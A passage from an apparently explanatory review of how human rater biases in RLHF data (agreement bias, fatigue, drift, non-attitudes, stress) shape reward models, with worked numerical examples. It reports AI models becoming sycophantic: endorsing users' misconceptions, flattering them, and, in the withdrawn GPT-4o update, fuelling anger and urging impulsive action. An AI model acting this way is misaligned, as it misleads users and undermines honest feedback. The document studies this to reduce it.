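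Some of this agreement was deserved because the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 14 to 15 percentage points in both HH and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, this margin was 3.4 points in HH and slightly negative in Community Alignment, but 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which is larger than Arena's margin for valid factual claims.

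Rewarding agreement can cause trouble in training even when the agreement is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

### Persuasive answers that are wrong

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a persuasive falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer agrees, and the other explains why the user is wrong. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

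Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when Claude 2 had rated the misconception as more likely to be true. None of the workers was the user who held the false belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered. They probably chose some wrong answers because they couldn't tell which one was true, which is also why confident wording influences raters.

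For 45% of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception higher than a correction with an explanation. It scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, though this second figure may reflect detail as much as agreement. Anthropic trained this reward model on both human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, so neither figure is a human error rate.

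### How people rate agreeable AI

More recent experiments let people talk to an agreeable AI and rate it. The largest set, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two experiments, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

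| Effect of an affirming AI, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

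However, in the live conversations, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, so participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being flattered.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, gently agreeable or strongly agreeable. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. They didn't rate either agreeable version significantly higher than the default.

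The objective version was also the most accurate when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to factual questions. It was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable version. But the default was already fairly agreeable, and each study had only about 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

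Agreement may improve ratings only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares responses ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". People trusted neutral or affirmative responses more than critical ones and thought them more competent, but these ratings fell once the responses became sycophantic. This fits the other two experiments if people mainly dislike disagreement and like only a limited amount of praise. A model with a single bonus that keeps growing with agreement would misrepresent such raters.

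### Whether people notice

People can recognise sycophancy when a researcher asks about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by more than two standard deviations.

People notice sycophancy less when they are busy with something else. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes 24 people who used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot to solve problems. Half said they noticed no difference, and the group's ratings of the two for helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the affirming AI as objective, fair or honest.

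Noticing flattery doesn't always put people off. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) summarises studies in which some users became sceptical of an AI that always agreed, while others accepted it. One said it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Scepticism may not protect people's judgment. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply about a dispute came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants thought less of the reply when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

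According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users check for sycophancy by asking other chatbots the same question, or by asking again while pretending to be a different person. A rater who sees two answers side by side can already compare them, and so might notice flattery more easily than a user in an ordinary chat. These experiments don't test that, because their participants rated whole conversations or single replies.

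### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses.

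A made-up example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on the thumbs signal, the honest answer leads by 0.2. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.1.

User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

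OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. The company presents its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Still, OpenAI blamed user feedback from the start, writing in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### When rater bias changes the model

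Shapira and colleagues work out when rater bias makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a learned reward r and KL penalty weight η, the formula used earlier for padding then gives the change in the share of endorsing responses as

Cov(A, e^(r/η)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Z is the average of e^(r/η). Both are calculated over the model's responses before training. Sycophancy therefore increases if responses that endorse the user's view tend to have larger values of e^(r/η), and decreases if corrections do.

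When the KL penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends on the reward gap, which is the average reward of endorsing responses minus the average reward of corrections.

To find the source of the reward gap, Shapira and colleagues study comparisons between an endorsing response and a correction. They calculate the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing response in each pair, then average over all pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, this average equals the reward gap, so rater bias creates a gap in favour of agreement when the average is above zero. If the choices don't fit the model, a small positive average may not be enough to create that gap.

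Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat, and the model agrees 20% of the time before training. Its agreeing answers are all equally good, and so are its corrections. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time, so the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If we set the reward of a correction to zero and η to 0.1, e^(r/η) is 7.44 for an agreeing answer and 1 for a correction.

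- Z is 0.2 × 7.44 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.29.
- The covariance is 0.2 × 7.44 − 0.2 × 2.29 = 1.03.
- The change is 1.03 / 2.29 = 0.45.

The model now agrees with the false belief 65% of the time. Small differences between groups of raters lead to very different models:

| Raters who choose the agreeing answer | Model agrees after training, η = 0.5 | Model agrees after training, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 14% | 3% |
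| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 36% | 94% |

Agreeing answers can also win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose 90% of them are mild and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the gushing answers pull its average reward 0.09 below that of the corrections. Very light training would make agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training, at η = 0.1, would raise it from 20% to about 93% of answers, because training could drop the gushing answers and keep the mild ones.

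Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. But they used different instructions to generate the two sets, so differences in style may explain part of the gap in scores.

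Training doesn't necessarily affect every kind of sycophancy in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy also existed before reinforcement learning began, so rater bias can't be the only source.

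### Judging answers to one's own question

Someone who rates answers to their own question may reward agreement because it is pleasant, or because they believe the false claim that the answer agrees with. A third-party rater isn't being flattered, but may share the false belief, find the false answer persuasive, or prefer the kinder reply out of sympathy for the user.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If the users who express the misconception judge the answers, the agreeing answer gets 70% of the votes. If third parties judge, it gets 42% when 30% of them share the misconception, and 54% when 60% do. Third-party judges would therefore help most with misconceptions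 that few other people hold.

Existing evidence doesn't settle whether people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena's visitors do judge answers to their own questions, and they strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. But the Arena also differs from the other datasets in its models, questions and instructions. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation raised the AI's quality ratings less when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's. That is the opposite of what the conjecture might suggest, but the people who imagined a conflict were still putting themselves in the user's place, and they read one reply instead of having a conversation. In a direct test, people would write questions, and both they and strangers would judge the same pairs of answers.

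Third-party raters also lack information that the user has. If a user writes "I've already tried restarting it", only the user knows whether that is true. A rater might prefer an answer that challenges the claim even when it is true and the user rightly wants an answer that accepts it.

### Warmth as part of a good answer

One objection is that people who ask for help often need encouragement, and a good adviser gives it. Someone who missed a friend's wedding to care for a sick child may have done nothing wrong, and telling them so is accurate as well as kind. Even when the user is mistaken, a correction that feels disrespectful may be less useful because the user stops listening.

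The objection is right about some of the evidence, since any count of how often raters choose the more agreeable answer includes cases where they are right to. The higher ratings for moderate validation in the five-level experiment may also reflect good judgment, because a response can acknowledge someone's view and still analyse it properly. A developer who penalised all agreement would make the model worse for users who are right.

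Warmth can be separated from agreement. Cheng and colleagues wrote affirming and critical replies, each in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but taking their side had a large effect on both. A model could therefore be friendly while telling users they are wrong, though users may still like it less than one that agrees.

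For factual questions, researchers can isolate the bias by using only prompts in which the user is mistaken and giving both answers the same tone. Personal questions are harder because they have no answer key. Cheng and colleagues used the consensus of Reddit users instead, and acknowledge that it may reflect the norms of a particular population. Someone with different norms could consider the same affirming reply good advice.

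## Fatigue, drift and unstable judgments

A rater's biases can change during the day. Someone who checks answers carefully at 9 a.m. may just be picking the longer ones by noon, and usually nothing in the dataset distinguishes the careful labels from the hasty ones.

### Three effects of a long session

A tired rater may misread more answers and click the wrong button more often, which lowers β. The rater may also start to rely on shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer or repeating the previous choice, which increases the bias terms. A rater's standard may drift too, with or without fatigue. For example, after reading dozens of incomplete answers, a rater may start to give completeness more weight than the instructions specify.

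To include all three effects, let β and the bias terms depend on n, the pair's place in the session:

P(A over B at place n) = sigmoid(βₙ(d + bₙ + cₙ))

Here d is the difference in latent quality, bₙ is the effect of shortcuts, and cₙ is the effect of the drifting standard on this pair. As before, positive values favour A.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs. In each pair, A is better by 1, but B is longer and more complete. The rater starts with β = 2 and no bias. By the last pair, β has fallen steadily to 1, shortcuts have reduced A's perceived lead by 0.8, and the rater's new standard has reduced it by another 0.4. The table gives the chance that the rater chooses A.

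| Place in the session | Only β changes | Only shortcuts grow | Only the standard drifts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Pair 50 | 81.8% | 76.9% | 83.2% | 64.6% |
| Pair 100 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 76.9% | 45.0% |

By the end, the rater chooses the worse answer more often than the better one. The extra noise slightly reduces these errors. If β had stayed at 2 while the other two effects grew, the rater would choose A only 40.1% of the time.

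Over the whole session, the rater chooses A about 65% of the time, and an analyst who assumed a fixed β and no bias would estimate β at 0.63. But in pairs where the longer answer is better by 1, the same rater is right about 91% of the time, which gives an estimate of 2.3, so no single β fits both kinds of pair.

Comparisons protect against one kind of drift. A rater who gets stricter during the day may think less of every answer, but the difference between the two answers in a pair stays the same because both lose the same amount. Drift matters in a comparison only when the rater starts to give one quality more weight relative to another. Repeatedly clicking the same side is also fairly harmless if the software randomizes which side each answer appears on.

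Most of the evidence on fatigue and drift comes from people who label one text at a time, without these protections.

### Longer runs and falling agreement

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students, all native speakers, marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. They worked through a training batch and then seven batches of 500, and the software recorded the time of every label.

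Agreement fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew longer, from between about 1.4 and 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was weaker for one of the three students. The other two, whose runs lengthened consistently, also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on, when agreement dropped most sharply. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that these two students were labelling on autopilot.

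The runs of identical labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because careful labelling also produces runs. In the final dataset, about 42% of tweets are negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. In random order, neighbouring labels would match 38% of the time, and the average run would be 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. In a batch with hardly any positive tweets, the average would be close to 2, so the increase could come partly from a change in the tweets. The fall in agreement is harder to explain that way, because agreement had almost no relationship with tweet length or with how clearly software recognised the language as Setswana.

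Speed was a poor sign of disagreement. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement then fell by 18 points between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about.

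The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. Near-perfect agreement could also mean that the students sometimes discussed the tweets, although the software hid their labels from one another. The students spread the later batches over more days, and those batches overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines. The dataset therefore shows labels getting less reliable over ten weeks of part-time work, which isn't the same as a rater tiring over an afternoon.

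### Standards that move

Judgments can also shift over a shorter timescale, depending on the order of questions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second.

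Kern and colleagues then tested five layouts of the same task on 917 people, who labelled up to 50 tweets each. In two of the layouts, people answered one question about all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again with the other question. They used each label less when its question came second. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

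Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made the second round less careful. Consistent with this, the models they trained were worse at predicting offensive-language labels from the second round than from the first, though they found no similar pattern for hate speech. But people in the second round had already read every tweet and judged it on a related question, so they might have answered differently even without fatigue.

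An annotator's judgment of one item can also depend on the previous one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found such effects in three crowdsourced datasets. An annotator may be more or less likely to repeat the label they just gave, and a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had begun looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. Gailit and colleagues point to similar order effects in hate speech labelling, reported by Beck and colleagues in 2024.

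Two of the Estonian annotators rated 250 of the texts again after four months. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other, while the correlation between the two annotators' new scores was 0.68. They may have moved toward a shared standard, but their scores would have changed even if their standards hadn't, because the researchers picked 220 of the 250 texts for their sharply conflicting original scores. Someone is more likely to have misjudged such texts the first time.

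Practice can also change an annotator's standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. One reported that getting tired, reading so many examples and forming ideas about them had changed what she or he noticed. To measure this drift, the team showed each annotator 40 early items from each batch again later, without saying they were repeats.

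In a comparison, both answers follow the same earlier items, so some of these effects would cancel. A run of cold, abrupt answers might make a rater more generous toward both of the next two answers. But it might also make the rater care more about warmth, which would favor the warmer of the two.

### Repeated comparisons of AI text

There is little direct evidence on fatigue in comparisons of AI text. The available studies mostly measure whether people repeat their choices.

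*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is about whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information from earlier chats. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. When they had called one answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better".

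If the two choices are independent and every pair is equally hard, a repeat rate of 68% means a rater picks the better answer about 80% of the time. This figure is rough because participants could call the answers "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat. The gap between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain, since it comes from just 46 and 29 comparisons.

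These results show that many choices are unstable, but not why. The participants may have been equally fresh in both sessions. Random noise alone could produce a 68% repeat rate, and so could a change of mind about how much personal information an answer should use.

Other tasks produce steadier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. However, similarity may be easier to judge consistently than which response is better.

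*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a task that could easily tire people. Seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, or about five hours in total at that pace. The researchers plotted time per pair to check for fatigue, and kept one very fast annotator's data partly because that person's pace stayed steady. However, annotators can work at a steady pace and still judge inconsistently, as the Setswana labels show.

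*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports a fatigue rate for side-by-side comparisons of responses, a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for five annotators making binary choices. Du doesn't define the measure, so the rate can't be converted into a change in β or in any bias.

Stronger evidence would require randomly placing the same pairs early in the session for some raters and late for others. If fatigue only lowers β, late choices should be less accurate by about the same amount whether the better answer is longer or shorter. If tired raters use length as a shortcut, accuracy should fall on pairs where the shorter answer is better and could rise on pairs where the longer one is. A drifting standard would be harder to identify, because a growing preference for completeness looks much like a growing preference for length. Pairs of equal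 length would help separate the two.

### Answers without an opinion

A rater's judgments may also be unstable because the rater never had an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little relation to their earlier ones. He concluded that many of them had no real attitude on the subject and answered anyway. Later research suggested that people give such answers, or non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

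Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish preferences that people construct on the spot from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about what a person values. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should give its opinion of a celebrity may work out an answer from whatever comes to mind, and something different may come to mind next time. If that person would choose A over B 75% of the time, the choices still reveal a weak preference, and training on them can be reasonable.

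They looked for both in PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by reading the content.

| Researchers' explanation | Cases | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
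| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 |

One person wrote "Hello" to a chatbot, which greeted them and offered help. The person scored this same reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

These 44 cases don't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. Some of the differences may also have been reasonable, because PRISM participants often scored several models' answers side by side. A plain greeting could get a low score next to a friendlier one and a high score next to a broken reply. When raters repeat a pairwise comparison, they see the same two answers, so this cause of instability is absent.

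Ghafouri and colleagues then analyzed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so they used seven pairs of similar prompts. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words, and for those pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated two similarly worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

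When the researchers split the raters at the median consistency, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the usual noise model fits this systematic difference poorly, because it assumes that errors scatter evenly around a true value.

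But the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that inconsistent people are more permissive. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 50. If attentive raters average 70, the random clicker will look 20 points more permissive without having any view.

The top of the scale can create a similar effect. Suppose two people's ratings each shift up or down by 25 points. The first person's ratings centre on 50, so they give 25 or 75. The second person's centre on 95, so they give 70 or 100, because the scale stops at 100. Their judgments are equally unstable, but the first person's scores differ by up to 50 points and the second's by only up to 30. People who rate most prompts as very harmful will therefore tend to look more consistent.

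Neither explanation applies to pairwise comparisons, where random clicking only pulls the vote toward an even split. The 18.6% figure also needs a baseline, since removing any large group of raters would change some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they also appear among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases reliably. They found no demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioural trait that predicted inconsistency well, so a developer couldn't easily screen out such raters in advance. Repeated items and a "no opinion" option would make non-attitudes easier to spot.

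But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developers meant something else. A rater who always picks the longer answer will also pass.

### When stress affects many raters

If tiredness or mood pushes raters in different directions, the effects should largely average out across a big workforce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress might instead push many raters the same way. They use "state" to mean a rater's mood, attention and self-control while working. They suspect that people under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge emotions immediately, validate unconditionally and are slow to move on to advice.

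In their model, each state has its own set of Bradley-Terry scores, and the training data is an average over all the states raters were in. Let p₀ be the chance of choosing the validating reply without stress, δ the amount that stress adds, and f the share of judgments that people make under stress. The share of votes for the validating reply is then

p₀ + f × δ

Suppose unstressed raters are evenly split, stress raises the chance of choosing the validating reply to 65%, and one judgment in five comes from a stressed rater. The validating reply gets 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 53% of the votes, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that started out giving each reply half the time would end up giving the validating one about 77% of the time.

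The shift survives averaging even if the raters never influence one another. It only needs stress to affect enough of them in the same direction. If raters also share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material, their errors will be correlated, and the dataset will contain less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each making one judgment. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of independent judgments is

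1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

Nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF raters, so the 0.1 is only an illustration. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes a chance result easier to mistake for a real preference. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters under the same strain may agree.

The hypothesis that strain makes raters fonder of emotional replies is plausible, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence for it. Most public reports of psychological strain concern people who moderate content or label harmful material, and it isn't known how often those people also compare chatbot answers. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one crowd worker said that a bad mood about how sensitive everyone is could lead them to label a tweet as "non-hate speech". Another said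 that hate speech work was so exhausting that they had to leave the computer every 30 minutes or so. These remarks make it believable that strain changes judgments, but the first worker described becoming more dismissive, so strain might make some raters impatient with emotional replies instead.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five untested predictions, four of them about the finished models. They expect validating language to be most common when users write about trauma or loneliness, and to take up more of the reply relative to advice. They also expect models from different groups of raters to differ most on emotional prompts, and affected models to offer support more often where others would refuse on safety grounds. The researchers recognise that developers could produce all of these patterns by deliberately training a model to be supportive.

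The remaining prediction is that raters should prefer unconditional validation more strongly the longer they have been exposed to distressing material. Testing it requires records of what each rater saw and chose, which companies keep private. Even with those records, researchers would have to separate the effect of exposure from changes in the conversations being rated, since a rater who moves on to more painful conversations may choose gentler replies because those conversations call for them.

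## Letting the noise parameter vary

With a fixed β, a hurried guess about an unfamiliar subject counts as much as an expert's considered choice. Researchers have therefore let β depend on the kind of feedback, the rater, the pair of answers, or which answer the rater chose. All these changes can reduce the damage from unreliable judgments, but most can't correct a bias that raters share.

During training, β controls how strongly each label affects the scores. If two answers start with equal scores, a label with β = 0.1 pushes them apart a tenth as strongly as one with β = 1, and a label with β = 0 has no effect.

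As noted earlier, lowering β for every label only stretches the scores, so what matters here is how β differs between labels.

### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated people teaching a robot to cross a grid of coloured squares. The robot had to work out how much the person valued each colour. It learned from demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, and the moment the person stopped it. People may be much better at giving one kind of feedback than another, since choosing between two routes is usually easier than demonstrating one.

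To estimate β, the researchers gave the simulated person four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then collected five more pieces of feedback about an unknown reward, and interpreted them in three ways:

- The default method assumed that β was 1.
- The fitted method used the β from calibration.
- The oracle used a perfect model of how the person made choices, including any bias.

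When the person's errors were pure noise, the fitted method did about as well as the oracle. It clearly beat the default when the noise was high.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases. Some were short-sighted, some paid attention only to the most intense moment of a route (extremal bias), and some overestimated or underestimated the chance of a good outcome (optimism or pessimism). When the robot learned from demonstrations, fitting β helped with short-sightedness and extremal bias but not with optimism. Even where it helped, the oracle often did much better.

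A fitted β is useful only if it still applies when the reward changes. β stayed about the same across rewards for short-sighted people but varied for optimistic people. At some strengths of optimism, no reward explained their behaviour well.

A length bias would cause a similar problem. If a rater with β = 1 adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score, the rater will appear to have a β of 1.8 when the developer calibrates on pairs where the longer answer is better by 1, but a β of 0.2 on pairs where the shorter answer is better by 1.

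A close fit also didn't guarantee that the robot could identify the true reward. The noise model fit extremely short-sighted people well, but the robot couldn't infer their reward because the model fit about equally well under many different ones.

The researchers also tested seven real people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. β may still matter for comparisons of chatbot answers, which can be much harder than comparing two routes on a grid.

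A chatbot developer might similarly fit one β to paid comparisons and another to users' thumbs-up ratings. But calibration requires people to judge by a known reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues pointed out that most text tasks don't have one.

### Why a low estimate is usually safer

In these experiments, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices, however low the assumed β is.

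For example, suppose a system starts by giving each of two answers a 50% chance of being better than the other by 1. The rater's true β is 0.5, so each choice is right 62% of the time. After five independent choices, the majority favours the wrong answer 28% of the time. If the wrong answer wins 3 to 2, a system with β set to 0.5 gives it a 62% chance of being better, while a system with β set to 5 gives it a 99.3% chance.

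This advice doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. In the example, the size of the difference was known, but a reward model can change the scale of its scores. Assuming β = 0.5 instead of 1 doubles the scores, which has the same effect as halving the KL penalty weight η. A cautious assumption about raters therefore leads to more aggressive training unless the developer rescales the scores.

### When a known bias helps

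Knowing the form of a bias can limit its damage and even make the bias useful. In simulations by Chan and colleagues in *Human irrationality*, some simulated people with biases revealed more about what they wanted than perfectly rational ones did, as long as the algorithm had the right model of the bias.

For example, a driver who plans far ahead merges into traffic in much the same way however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges normally. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore reveals how much they care about speed.

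With four possible rewards, an algorithm could learn at most log 4, or about 1.39, units of information. It learned 0.004 units from drivers who planned seven steps ahead and 0.696 from those who planned three.

The same can happen with text. Suppose a rater makes no random errors but always adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score. If this rater picks the shorter answer, that answer must be better by more than 0.8, though the developer can conclude this only if they know the size of the bias. The same choice by an unbiased rater would show only that the shorter answer is better.

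Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes left the algorithm further from the truth than ignoring the person's behaviour would have.

That seems to conflict with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that a noise model can help even when people are biased. But Chan and colleagues assumed β = 10, so overconfidence may have caused some of the harm. They also found that in many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming noise. An approximate model of a bias may therefore be enough, although they gave the algorithm the type of bias instead of having it learn the type from behaviour.

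### Raters with different reliability

In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) estimate each rater's β and the scores together, without a calibration test. They assume all raters share the same underlying preferences.

For example, if one rater chooses A over B 73% of the time and another does so 62% of the time, their log-odds are about 1 and 0.5. Each rater's log-odds equal their β times the same score difference, so the first rater's β must be about twice the second's. The score difference is unknown, so the method finds only the ratios between raters' β values. A rater may see each pair only once, so the estimate has to combine many pairs.

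*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) refines this idea with an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimates of the rewards and of each worker's reliability. In tests on real and synthetic data, the algorithm coped well with workers who answered carelessly for money and workers who deliberately gave wrong answers. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) also estimates quality and rater reliability together, using a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model.

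A developer who knows each rater's β can sometimes learn more by asking a less reliable rater. Suppose A is better than B by either 1 or 2. A rater with β = 10 chooses A more than 99.9% of the time in both cases, so the developer can learn almost nothing about the size of the gap from their choices. A rater with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

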